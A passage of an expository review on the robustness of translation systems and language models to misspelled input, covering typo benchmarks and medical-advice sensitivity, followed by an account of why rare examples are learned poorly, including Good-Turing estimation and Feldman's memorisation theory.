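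Weber and colleagues avoided uncertainty about the training data by generating it. Their models had to rewrite each symbol of a sequence as three symbols from a matching alphabet. The training sequences were five to ten symbols long, with no repeats, so a sequence of eleven could never appear in training. They trained 50 models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. On ordinary sequences, every model was at least 99.7% accurate. On sequences of 11 to 15 symbols, average accuracy was 32%, ranging from 0.15% for the worst model to 97.6% for the best. The task is artificial, but it shows that high average accuracy may reveal little about performance on inputs outside the training distribution. The variation between models is also a reason for caution about small differences in Belinkov and Bisk's tables, which give one score per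 system rather than a range over repeated training runs.

Belinkov and Bisk's tables describe whole test sets full of errors, but real text is much cleaner. For *MTNT*, Michel and Neubig (2018) collected Reddit posts and ran the English text in their test sets through the checker Grammarly. They estimated that 2.18% of English tokens are misspelled, according to *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024). Natural noise in Belinkov and Bisk's German talks was about eighteen times as dense. At Reddit's rate, if misspellings fall at random, roughly 36% of twenty-word sentences contain at least one. Users may therefore often write sentences with misspellings, even if a given misspelled word is rare in the system's training data.

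Belinkov and Bisk's scores don show how many of those sentences are badly mistranslated, which is what matters for the loss tail. The earlier calculation, which assumes that each misspelling spoils only its own word, predicts that at 2.18% Nematus would fall from 34.22 BLEU to about 32.4. BLEU would also be about 32.4 if six in seven misspelled sentences were translated as well as their clean versions and the rest turned into unrelated text of the same length.

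## Whether later and larger models still break on misspelled text

Training on scrambled letters and keyboard typos raised Belinkov and Bisk's German score on human misspellings by less than two points. If that result held for translation systems in general, developers would need a collection of real misspellings for every language they support. In 2019, however, Vladimir Karpukhin and three colleagues at Facebook argued in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that training on computer-generated errors can prepare a system for human errors, provided the generated errors are of the right kinds and in the right amount.

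### Noise training and human errors

Karpukhin and colleagues used the same TED talks to train a *transformer*, the architecture behind almost all current language models, with character filters like charCNN's for reading the source. Their training program left 60% of source words unchanged and made one of four errors in the rest, each in 10% of all words: deleting a letter, inserting one, substituting a random one or swapping two neighbouring letters. It generated new errors on every pass through the data. They kept the human errors, mostly from Wikipedia edits, for the test and inserted them at several densities. These are the BLEU scores for German.

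| Test words misspelled | Clean training | Noise training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 |

At the highest error density, noise training recovered half of the BLEU lost to the errors in one language, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. Training on synthetic errors can therefore help with human ones, though most of the loss remained in French and Czech.

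When misspellings are about as common as in ordinary writing, there is little left to gain. With 2.4% of words misspelled, close to the estimate for Reddit posts, the German system gained 0.22 BLEU, less than it lost on clean text. With 1.6% misspelled, the Czech system did slightly worse than before. BLEU can't show whether the German gain came from tiny improvements in many sentences or large improvements in a few.

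Karpukhin and colleagues also trained German systems on one type of error alone, or on three of the four types, and tested them at the highest density of errors. The results depended on which types the training data included.

| Error type | Trained on this type alone | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |

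Without deletions, the mixture gained only 2.5 points over clean training, close to what Belinkov and Bisk found with rules that never deleted a letter. On this evidence, the two experiments hardly conflict, since deletions transfer to human errors better than swaps and substitutions, which transfer poorly.

The second column is harder to interpret than the first, because the share of words with errors rises from 10% when a system trains on one type of error to 40% when it trains on all four. Besides choosing different errors, Belinkov and Bisk (2018) used an older architecture than the 2019 set-up, misspelled almost every word they could and kept no clean sentences in the mixture. The clean words in the 2019 mixture probably explain why training on it did so little harm to performance on ordinary text.

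Both experiments used test sets that Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, call "hybrid", meaning that a program inserted real misspellings into the sentences. Karpukhin and colleagues also tested Reddit posts with their original errors. Noise training made almost no difference on these posts. BLEU fell from 21.1 to 20.6 from English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 from French to English. Many unusual spellings in the posts are abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", which single-letter errors do not imitate. Slang, new names and emoticons cause further problems.

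Sperduti and Moreo report that few new methods for handling misspellings have appeared since large language models arrived, and they suspect this is because experiments on such models cost too much. Another possible reason is that these models handle misspellings well enough without new methods.

### Four generations of translation systems

Ben Peters and André Martins tested that possibility in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* by translating sentences from FLORES-200, a multilingual test set, between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese, in both directions. Before translation, a program put errors into 10% to 100% of the source words. It swapped two neighbouring letters, dropped a letter, doubled one, or replaced one with its neighbour on that language's keyboard. For Korean, it first split the syllable blocks into single keystrokes.

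OPUS, the oldest kind of system in the test, is a family of small models with 74 to 235 million parameters, each of which translates one language into one other. NLLB is a single model with 3.3 billion parameters that covers 202 languages. Tower is a language model with 7 billion parameters that its developers derived from Llama 2 and tuned for translation. The last system is a version of GPT-3.5 from late 2023, whose size and training data are unknown. None of the open models was trained specifically to handle noise.

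Peters and Martins scored the translations with COMET and gave it the clean source sentence, so that it judged each translation against what the writer had meant. They then reduced each series of scores to one number. Let $p$ be the share of misspelled words and $\Delta(p)$ the change in COMET compared with clean text. The *COMET-slope* is the number $b$ that best fits

$$\Delta(p) \approx b\,p$$

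The slope $b$ is the number of points a system is predicted to lose if every word contains an error ($p = 1$). The results for English to French were as follows.

| System | Clean COMET | Swap | Drop | Double | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.02 | −64.33 | −47.42 | −73.35 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | −21.81 | −21.56 | −3.60 | −25.07 |
| Tower | 88.79 | −18.70 | −18.64 | −2.88 | −27.13 |
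| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 | −7.32 | −1.32 | −8.17 |

The four systems are within 1.1 points of each other on clean text, so a developer who compared them only on clean text would learn almost nothing about how differently swaps affect them. If half the words contain a swap, OPUS should lose 0.5 × 71.02 = 35.5 points and end at about 52, while GPT-3.5 should lose 2.2 and end at about 87. At Reddit's rate of 2.18%, the predicted losses are 1.5 points for OPUS and 0.1 for GPT-3.5.

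The prediction for Reddit's rate is rough. In a line fitted through zero, each noise level's weight grows with the square of $p$. If the levels were ten equal steps, the five noisiest would have 86% of the weight. The slope therefore mainly describes text with errors in more than half the words, which hardly anyone writes.

OPUS had the steepest decline for every language pair and every type of error. GPT-3.5 had the shallowest in every case except doubled letters in Korean text, where NLLB lost slightly less. GPT-3.5 also lost most of its lead on swaps when translating from Korean to English. Its slope there was −20.89, close to NLLB's −22.89, while its slopes for swaps in the other seven directions were between −3.76 and −6.78.

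### Average decline and ruined sentences

A COMET-slope describes an average over sentences. GPT-3.5's loss of 4.46 points could mean that every sentence lost about 4.5, or that one sentence in fifteen lost 67 and the others lost nothing.

A small mean loss does limit how many sentences can have severe losses. If errors in the source never improve a translation's score, the share of sentences that lose $d$ points or more can't exceed the mean loss divided by $d$ (Markov's inequality). With a swap in every word, at most 8.9% of GPT-3.5's French translations could have lost 50 points or more. Because no sentence can lose more than 100 points, OPUS's mean loss implies that at least two fifths of its translations lost that much. The later model, GPT-3.5, therefore had fewer severe losses on very noisy text.

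At Reddit's error rate, the same calculation puts the share at no more than 0.2% for GPT-3.5 and 3.1% for OPUS. The true shares may be far lower, or may even be the same for both systems. At GPT-3.5's upper limit, a service that translates a million sentences a day would still ruin 2,000 of them. The slope also doesn't measure how bad the worst translations are. Measuring that would require the individual scores at a realistic density of errors, for instance a CVaR for each system on the same posts.

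Some of the remaining errors may also have become harder to notice. Peters and Martins measured fluency by how well another language model, GPT-2, could predict the output. As they added swaps to French sentences, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English, even though NLLB's slope from French to English was −20.75. A reader who doesn't know French would have little reason to suspect that a fluent translation is wrong.

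### Size, languages and tokens

OPUS is at least fourteen times smaller than the open systems that outperformed it, and each of its models handles only two languages. To test whether either difference explained the result, Peters and Martins repeated the English–French swaps with M2M-1.2B, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, and with smaller versions of NLLB. The NLLB version with 1.3 billion parameters declined about as slowly as the full one, while M2M-1.2B declined nearly as fast as OPUS. Even an NLLB version with 600 million parameters did better than M2M-1.2B. That version was trained on the outputs of a model with 54 billion parameters, so its size may understate what went into it. Size and multilinguality may both help, but they don't ensure that a model is robust to misspelled text.

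Tokenization is another possible explanation. Typos usually raise *fertility*, the average number of subword tokens per word. With keyboard typos in every English word, fertility rose from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. A twenty-word sentence would grow from about 25 tokens to 54 in OPUS and 45 in GPT-3.5. Longer sequences also take longer to translate.

Fertility can't account for the whole ranking. NLLB's rose least, from 1.40 to 2.20, yet its slope on keyboard typos is three times as steep as GPT-3.5's. Tokenization doesn't fully explain the Korean results either. Tower splits even a clean Korean word into 6.4 tokens on average, so one wrong keystroke leaves most of them intact. On a scale of 0 to 100, its clean and misspelled token sequences overlapped by 71.9, against 42.3 for NLLB, yet their slopes on keyboard typos from Korean to English were close, at −23.80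 and −26.41. Peters and Martins don't identify the cause. Training data is a plausible one, since text from the web contains misspellings, but they did not vary it.

### Reddit posts, tweets and correction

The systems ranked in the same order on Reddit posts as on clean text, but the gaps between them were wider. For English-to-French translation, OPUS had a COMET score of 77.51, NLLB 79.20, Tower 80.65 and GPT-3.5 81.33. Further training on such posts raised OPUS to 79.37, slightly above the untuned NLLB. The posts have no clean versions for comparison, so the effect of misspellings on the scores can't be separated from the effects of slang and subject matter.

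To separate the two, Peters and Martins translated tweets from MultiLexNorm, which pairs each tweet with a hand-corrected version. Because the collection has no reference translations, they used a model that estimates translation quality without them to score the translations of the raw and corrected tweets. From English to German, scores were lower for raw tweets than for corrected ones by 6.54 points for OPUS, 2.73 for NLLB, 1.74 for Tower and 1.15 for GPT-3.5. The annotators had marked 6.9% of the English words as non-standard. OPUS thus lost about six times as much as GPT-3.5, whereas with artificial swaps, also from English to German, it had lost nineteen times as much. The later models still do better on real errors, but by a smaller margin than the synthetic test suggests.

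Peters and Martins also tested *source correction*, in which a separate program repairs the text before translation, as Google's spell checkers had done for Belinkov and Bisk. They tried JamSpell, a fast conventional checker that processes three words at a time, and mT5-Large, a 1.2-billion-parameter neural model they trained to rewrite whole sentences. On English text with errors in at least half the words, mT5 raised OPUS's French score by more than 40 points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 became slightly worse. On clean text, mT5 never lowered a score by more than 0.11 points.

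Both correctors lowered every system's score on Reddit posts by at least a point. Peters and Martins also looked at single sentences for Tower.

| Corrector | COMET | Translations improved | Translations worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.65 | | |
| JamSpell | 79.17 | 9.4% | 23.8% |
| mT5 | 79.34 | 29.2% | 34.5% |

The two correctors have nearly the same mean score, but mT5 changes the quality of almost two thirds of the translations and JamSpell of only one third. Always picking the best of the three translations would give a score of 81.59, so correction does improve the translations of some posts. These shares don't distinguish a trivial loss of quality from a ruined sentence, and Peters and Martins give no average over the worst cases.

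### Language models on other tasks

In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) tested nine models, with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters, in six languages. They built a dictionary of misspellings from one-character corrections in Wikipedia's edit history. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, sort spoken-style commands by intent, and mark the names of people, places and organisations. The edit history contained few misspelled names, so the researchers used simulated keyboard errors for the third task. Roughly one word in ten contained an error.

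The drops, in percentage points and averaged over languages, look like this for four of the models.

| Model | Inference | Intent | Names | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT (0.2 billion) | 6.47 | 0.72 | 3.87 | 3.58 |
| Falcon (7 billion) | 5.70 | 0.62 | 4.69 | 3.67 |
| BLOOM (7 billion) | 5.38 | 0.59 | 8.32 | 4.27 |
| mT5 (13 billion) | 4.37 | 0.34 | 1.94 | 2.27 |

The overall drops for all nine models lie between 2.27 and 4.27 points, but the easy intent task lowers all of these averages. On English inference, mBERT lost 10.6 points.

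Drops in percentage points also understate the effect of typos on the strongest models. On English inference, the largest mT5's accuracy fell from 91.28% to 86.03%, a drop half as large as mBERT's. But its error rate rose by about 60%, from 8.7% to 14.0%, and mBERT's also rose by about 60%. The increase was between 60% and 75% for eight of the nine models. The exception was the smallest mT5, whose error rate was much higher to begin with and rose by 31%. Larger models made fewer mistakes with and without typos, but typos increased their mistakes by a similar proportion.

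Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 more recent open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Their program, MulTypo, simulates typing errors on each language's keyboard. It alters longer words more often, swaps letters only if different hands type them, and does not change numbers. With typos in 10% of words, the relative drop in score shrank from 9.9% for the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma to 3.7% for the largest. In the Qwen family, the drop rose from 5.7% to 8.2% and then returned to 5.7% as size increased, so larger models were not reliably more robust. Worked examples in the prompt raised scores but did not reduce the drop.

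The two studies disagree about which tasks and languages are most sensitive to typos. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found that inference was the most sensitive task and English the most sensitive language. Zhao and colleagues found that inference was the least sensitive task and that English was among the least affected languages, while Bengali, Hindi and Russian often lost more accuracy. The results differ partly because the studies compared inference with different tasks. Typos harmed inference more than sorting commands, but less than multi-step arithmetic, on which the Qwen models fell from around 40% to 27% when 70% of words had typos. The studies also introduced errors into different words. The Wikipedia dictionary altered about twice as many verbs in English as in the other languages.

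Simulated typing errors may understate the harm that human typos do to a model's performance. Zhao and colleagues tested one Gemma model on simulated errors from MulTypo and human errors from the Wikipedia dictionary. With 70% of words affected, it solved 38.8% of the arithmetic problems with MulTypo's errors and 16.4% with Wikipedia's. Its translation score was 29.68 with MulTypo's errors and 22.47 with Wikipedia's. Some of the Wikipedia pairs replace a word with a different word, which destroys meaning as well as spelling, so the real gap between human and simulated typos is probably smaller than these results suggest.

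Typos also lowered accuracy on harder problems. On 60 competition mathematics problems from 2025 and 2026, they lowered the accuracy of nearly all the Qwen3 models in nearly all of the five languages tested. Each problem counts for 1.7 percentage points, so small differences mean little. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that three models all did worse on legal questions when every second, third or fourth word had a typo, and that the size of the drop varied enough between models that it might change their ranking.

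Most of this work also leaves out people who don't type letter by letter. Writers of Chinese and Japanese usually type the sound of a word and choose the characters from a list, so a slip can produce a word that is wrong but correctly written. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most robustness studies focus on English.

All these results are averages over right and wrong answers, so they show that typos still make errors more frequent but not how severe those errors are.

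### Medical questions

Misspelling some words does more harm than misspelling others. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from tables of clinical trials. Using lower case, brand names for drugs or abbreviations changed its accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.3 points, while typos in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. A benchmark that spreads typos evenly through a text will mostly misspell words that the answer does not depend on.

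Some errors in medical advice are also more serious than others, because sending home a patient who needs care is usually worse than calling in one who doesn't. In 2025, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues used this difference to look beyond accuracy in *The Medium is the Message*. They altered about 200 patient messages in nine ways, including adding typos, extra spaces and more colourful language. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med then advised each patient. The smaller Llama 3 model also extracted from every reply, including its own, whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. Because the models sampled their answers, advice could change by chance, so the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when a model answered the original message again.

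Overall accuracy did not change, but certain harmful errors became more common. Suppose a model wrongly sends home 2 patients in 100 and wrongly calls in 8. After a change of wording, it wrongly sends home 5 and wrongly calls in 5. Its accuracy is 90% both times, but three more patients go without care they need.

The evidence on typos alone is weaker than the publicity suggested. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a rise of 7 to 9 percent in advice to manage at home. In the paper, the 7.0-point figure for typos is the increase in how often that advice changed in either direction. Changes towards managing at home rose by 0.96 points with a margin of 2.64, which is compatible with no effect. Those that were mistakes according to clinicians' labels rose by 1.79 points with a margin of 1.59. This measure doesn't subtract helpful changes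 from harmful ones, so it would also rise if advice simply became more erratic. Colourful language had a clearer effect, increasing the same kind of mistake by 5.90 points.

In a separate test, the four models had to diagnose patients in 1,333 written cases, some presented as simulated conversations. Here, typos did lower the average, by 6.5 to 7.5 points depending on the format.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on cases that varied in tone and gender, but it did not test spelling. GPT-4o gave the right advice in 91.7% of the unaltered cases, against 90.5% for the physicians, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when patients described the same symptoms in colourful language. Because rewriting a case can accidentally change the medical facts, the researchers also looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority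 advice stayed the same. On these, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. MedGemma-27B was the least accurate of the five models on unaltered cases but also the steadiest, falling by only 1.3 points.

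## Why rare examples are learned poorly

Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN translated German with keyboard typos almost as well as clean German once its training text contained such typos. A shortage of training examples may also explain why models do badly on rare inputs in general.

1. Real data contain many kinds of example that are each rare.
2. A training set holds only a few examples of most rare kinds, and none of some.
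3. The common examples do not settle the right answers for the rare ones.

Where all three hold, a model's errors will gather on the rare kinds.

### How much of the data is rare

Large collections of photographs and text contain many kinds of examples that each appear rarely. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) cites SUN, a set of photographs for object detection in which a few object classes have very many examples and most have few. The same is true within classes such as buses and people, where a few combinations of visible parts are common and many others are rare.

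Text is a more extreme case, because people constantly produce sentences that nobody has written before. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, expect new sentences to keep appearing even in samples many orders of magnitude larger than any existing training set. Each new sentence is very improbable, but together such sentences make up a large part of the language. Rarity matters far less in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits that is much less varied, with thousands of examples in each of its ten classes.

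A training set also provides an estimate of what is missing from it. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing. If $N_1$ of $n$ examples are the only ones of their kind, then

$$P(\text{next example is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

If 600 of 10,000 training examples are each the only one of their kind, about 6% of future inputs will come from kinds that never appeared in training. This is because a training example removed at random can be treated as a new input, and in 600 of the 10,000 possible cases, the remaining 9,999 examples contain nothing of its kind.

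The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training set, and that someone can sort the examples into kinds. Photographs and sentences are hard to sort, because finer categories produce more kinds with a single example, which raises the estimate. The 6% is a share of inputs, not an error rate. The model may get some of those inputs right, depending on what it can infer from the kinds it has seen.

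### What common examples reveal about rare ones

For some tasks, common examples teach a model nearly everything it needs to handle rare ones. A model that has learned how English forms the past tense can usually give the right form of a verb it has seen only once. Common examples don't help with birthdays, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats birthdays as an example of arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. It derives a bound that Kalai and Vempala had proved in 2024. After a language model is first trained to predict text, its rate of false answers on such facts should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.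 The link comes from Good-Turing estimation, which uses the share of facts seen once to estimate the share never seen, and the model can only guess at facts it has never seen.

The third premise therefore holds for birthdays but mostly not for regular verbs. Many inputs fall between these two cases. An unfamiliar misspelling still has most of its letters in place, and a photograph of a rare bird still shows wings and a beak. How well the argument explains a model's errors depends on how much the model can infer from such clues.

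### Feldman's long-tail theory

Image classifiers often reach 95–100% accuracy on their training data but only 50–80% on new images. To fit the training data so closely, they must learn the labels of highly unusual images and even of mislabelled ones. Feldman argues that learning these labels can be necessary for high accuracy on new images, whereas in traditional theory it is useless at best.

In his model, each class is a mixture of many groups of similar examples (subpopulations). Pictures of birds, for instance, differ by species, camera angle and setting. A few groups are common and many are rare. The learning algorithm isn't given the frequency of each group in advance, and it may be unable to label examples from a group correctly until it has trained on at least one of them.

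Suppose a training set of 50,000 pictures contains exactly one of a bird hanging upside down. If such pictures make up about one in 50,000 inputs, learning the label improves accuracy by about 1/50,000. If the picture is a one-off that will never recur, learning its label doesn't improve accuracy at all. One picture isn't enough to tell which case applies. An algorithm that skips every unusual picture loses accuracy on all the groups that do recur, and in a long-tailed distribution those groups add up to a substantial share of inputs. To avoid that loss, the algorithm has to learn the one-offs as well.

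Feldman gives a precise definition of learning a label in this way. For a training algorithm $A$, a training set $S$ and an example $(x_i, y_i)$ in it, the *memorisation value* is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = P_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - P_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example, and the probabilities cover the randomness of training. If 95% of models trained with the upside-down bird label it correctly, but only 20% of models trained without it do, its memorisation value is 0.75. An ordinary picture of a sparrow has a value near zero, because models label it correctly either way. The average value over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. A classifier that gets 100% of its training pictures and 75% of new ones right thus has an average value of about 0.25.

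The main theorem states what it costs to leave rare examples unlearned. In its simplest form, for data without wrong labels,

$$\text{error}(A) \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[m_1]$$

where $m_1$ is the number of training examples that appear once and that the trained model still gets wrong. The factor $\tau_1$ is the average true frequency of whatever appeared exactly once:

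$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

A group with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once in $n$ draws with probability proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the mean of $\alpha$ weighted by that probability.

Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of input whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each one left unlearned adds about 0.47/50,000 to the error. With ten equally common labels, he estimates that the lowest possible error is about 15% and that an algorithm that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

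By the Good-Turing estimate, 17% of new inputs are of kinds absent from training. The best algorithm makes all its errors on these inputs, where it has to guess among ten labels and is wrong nine times in ten, so its error rate is 0.17 × 0.9 ≈ 15%. Kinds seen once make up another 0.17 × 0.47 ≈ 8% of new inputs. An algorithm that ignores them also gets nine tenths of those wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to its error rate. With ten times as many training examples, the share of unseen inputs would fall to about 2.4%, though only because this example has a limit of 50,000 kinds.

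The third premise is true in the example by construction, because knowing the label of one kind of input doesn't help predict the label of another. The example therefore shows what follows from the premises, but not whether they hold for real data. Photographs never recur exactly, so to apply the theorem to them, Feldman also has to assume that learning one member of a group helps a model classify the others. He proves this for some simple classifiers and considers it likely for deep networks.

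Under this theory, memorisation should not help when hardly any groups have a frequency near $1/n$, because $\tau_1$ is then negligible. A model also does better to ignore a wrong label in a well-populated group, because it can learn the right one from the other members.

*Differentially private* training, which strictly limits the influence of any single example, produces results that fit the theory. In experiments by Papernot and colleagues that Feldman cites, it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, which vary more. But private training also adds noise to the learning process, so the drop in accuracy may not come entirely from rare examples.

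### Tests on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real pictures. Measuring memorisation values directly would have meant removing each example in turn and retraining many times, which comes to millions of runs for 50,000 examples. They instead trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data. They then estimated each picture's memorisation value as the difference in accuracy on that picture between the networks trained with it and those trained without it.

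In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of training pictures had memorisation values of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of randomly chosen pictures. A random 32% of the training set also includes about a third of the memorised pictures, and this overlap helps explain why the gap is small.

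A second experiment gives stronger evidence. If the theory is right, some memorised training pictures should each noticeably improve accuracy on a particular test picture. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test pictures with the same label, where the training picture had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points.

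| Dataset | Pairs found | Test pictures affected | Affected by a single training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depend on only one training image, as expected if the two belong to a group with a single training example. MNIST has thousands of similar digits and almost no such pairs.

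Feldman and Zhang then removed the training pictures in these pairs from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. This took out at most 1,015 of the 50,000 training pictures, or 2%, but overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

The strongest pairs make memorisation look more useful than it is. When a training picture raised accuracy on a test picture by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs, an artefact of how the datasets were assembled. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and in most of those pairs the pictures look alike without coming from the same series.

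Feldman and Zhang also retrained only the last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, using features learned from the whole training set. Just 38 training pictures then had memorisation values above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for complete networks. They infer that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers, where training has already moved an unusual picture close to others of its class.

On inspection, the pictures with high memorisation values were a mixture of unusual but correct examples, highly ambiguous ones and wrong labels. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise research on the theory for treating these alike and call for separating rare classes, unusual members of a class, and noise. The distinction matters to developers because a training method that suppresses wrong labels may also suppress valid rare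 cases. In Feldman's argument, the learning algorithm can't tell a valid rare case from a wrong label given only one example. The distinction is compatible with this, because a person who looks at the picture often can.

### Tests on language tasks

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the comparison with text. They adapted DistilBERT, a small language model, to three tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. Each task had about 7,000 to 10,000 training examples. They scored memorisation by approximating mathematically how the model's confidence in the right answer would change if an example counted slightly less in training.

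The film review dataset labels each sentence and the phrases within it, which made it possible to measure how typical an example is. The table gives the average share of positive phrases.

| Training sentences | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Most memorised 10% | 35.80% | 74.00% |
| All | 23.24% | 86.39% |
| Least memorised 10% | 14.92% | 94.52% |

The most memorised negative sentences contain unusually many positive phrases. One praises a film's opening at length before condemning the rest, while "A mess" had a memorisation score of zero. In all three tasks, removing the most memorised examples lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of randomly chosen examples.

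These results support the idea that models memorise atypical examples and benefit from doing so, but they are weaker evidence about rare examples. Reviews that mix praise and blame are hard to classify but not obviously rare. Zheng and Jiang measured the balance of positive and negative phrases in a sentence, but did not count how many similar sentences the training set contained.

### Rare sentences

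For a language model, rarity has a more exact meaning, because every sentence has a probability. Nobody knows the true probability of a sentence in English, however, so it is normally impossible to check whether a model has it right. LeBrun and colleagues got round this by building a language whose probabilities they knew. They trained a model of the GPT-2 family on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated whatever it generated as the language. They then trained other models on a million of its sentences and compared the probabilities those models gave to 500,000 new ones with the true values:

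$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x)$$

where $p_M$ is the trained model's probability and $p_L$ the true one. An error of −2 means that the model gives the sentence about 14% of the probability it should have. The true probabilities vary enormously. "So what's going to happen?" is about 28 billion times as probable in this language as a sentence about fisheries in a global financial crisis.

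LeBrun and colleagues found that the models gave too little probability to sentences of the language, and that the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. The models gave too much probability to ill-formed strings, not to common sentences. The researchers made these strings by altering real sentences.

Some shortfall is unavoidable because, by a standard result in information theory, the average of this error over sentences drawn from the true language is negative for any imperfect model. The error's relation to rarity is more informative. "Rare" here partly means "long", since the probability of a sentence is a product with one factor for each token.

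More training data reduced the problem but did not remove it. After training on 30 million sentences, the models still gave too little probability to sentences they had not seen. On the original training set, a medium-sized GPT-2 model came close to the true probabilities of both common and rare sentences after about five passes, so the difficulty was evidently with rare sentences it had not seen.

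The experiment used small models, and the artificial language came from the same family of models, which should have made it easier to learn than English. The experiment also measured probabilities, so it doesn't show how often a model will generate false statements.

### Rare facts

Researchers have studied factual questions more directly, by comparing accuracy on a fact with how often the fact appears in the training text. Counting these appearances is difficult because a text may refer to the Buffalo Bills as "Buffalo" or "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained twelve small models on English Wikipedia after automatically marking every mention of a person, place or thing, including indirect ones. This let them count the passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. They compared their models with others of similar size on PopQA,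 a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity.

| Model | All questions | Subject and answer often appear together |
|---|---|---|
| LMEnt | 7.4% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.7% | 67% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 13.9% | 74% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 14.9% | 73% |

The models differ by at most 8 points on the frequent facts, but the best overall score is twice the worst. Gottesman and colleagues attribute most of the gap between their own models and the two strongest models to rare facts. During training, models learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but they also forgot the frequent ones more often. They learned facts better from passages that named the subject than from passages that used a pronoun or description.

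*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, rises with both the frequency of the person or thing asked about and the frequency of the name used in the question. A model may therefore answer a question correctly but fail when the same question uses a less familiar name.

Larger models know more rare facts. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy on rare facts rose almost exactly in proportion to the logarithm of model size within one family of models. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) extends this to scholarly references, which language models often invent. In simplified form, it finds that

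$$\text{recall} \approx \sigma(a\log N + b\log f + c)$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $f$ is how well the training data cover the topic, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. At the bottom of the curve, models produce plausible references from a template. Recall then improves steadily until it levels off. Because frequent topics are already near the top, a larger model gains mainly on rarer ones. The formula explains about 60% of the variation among 16 models, so a good deal depends on something other than size and frequency.

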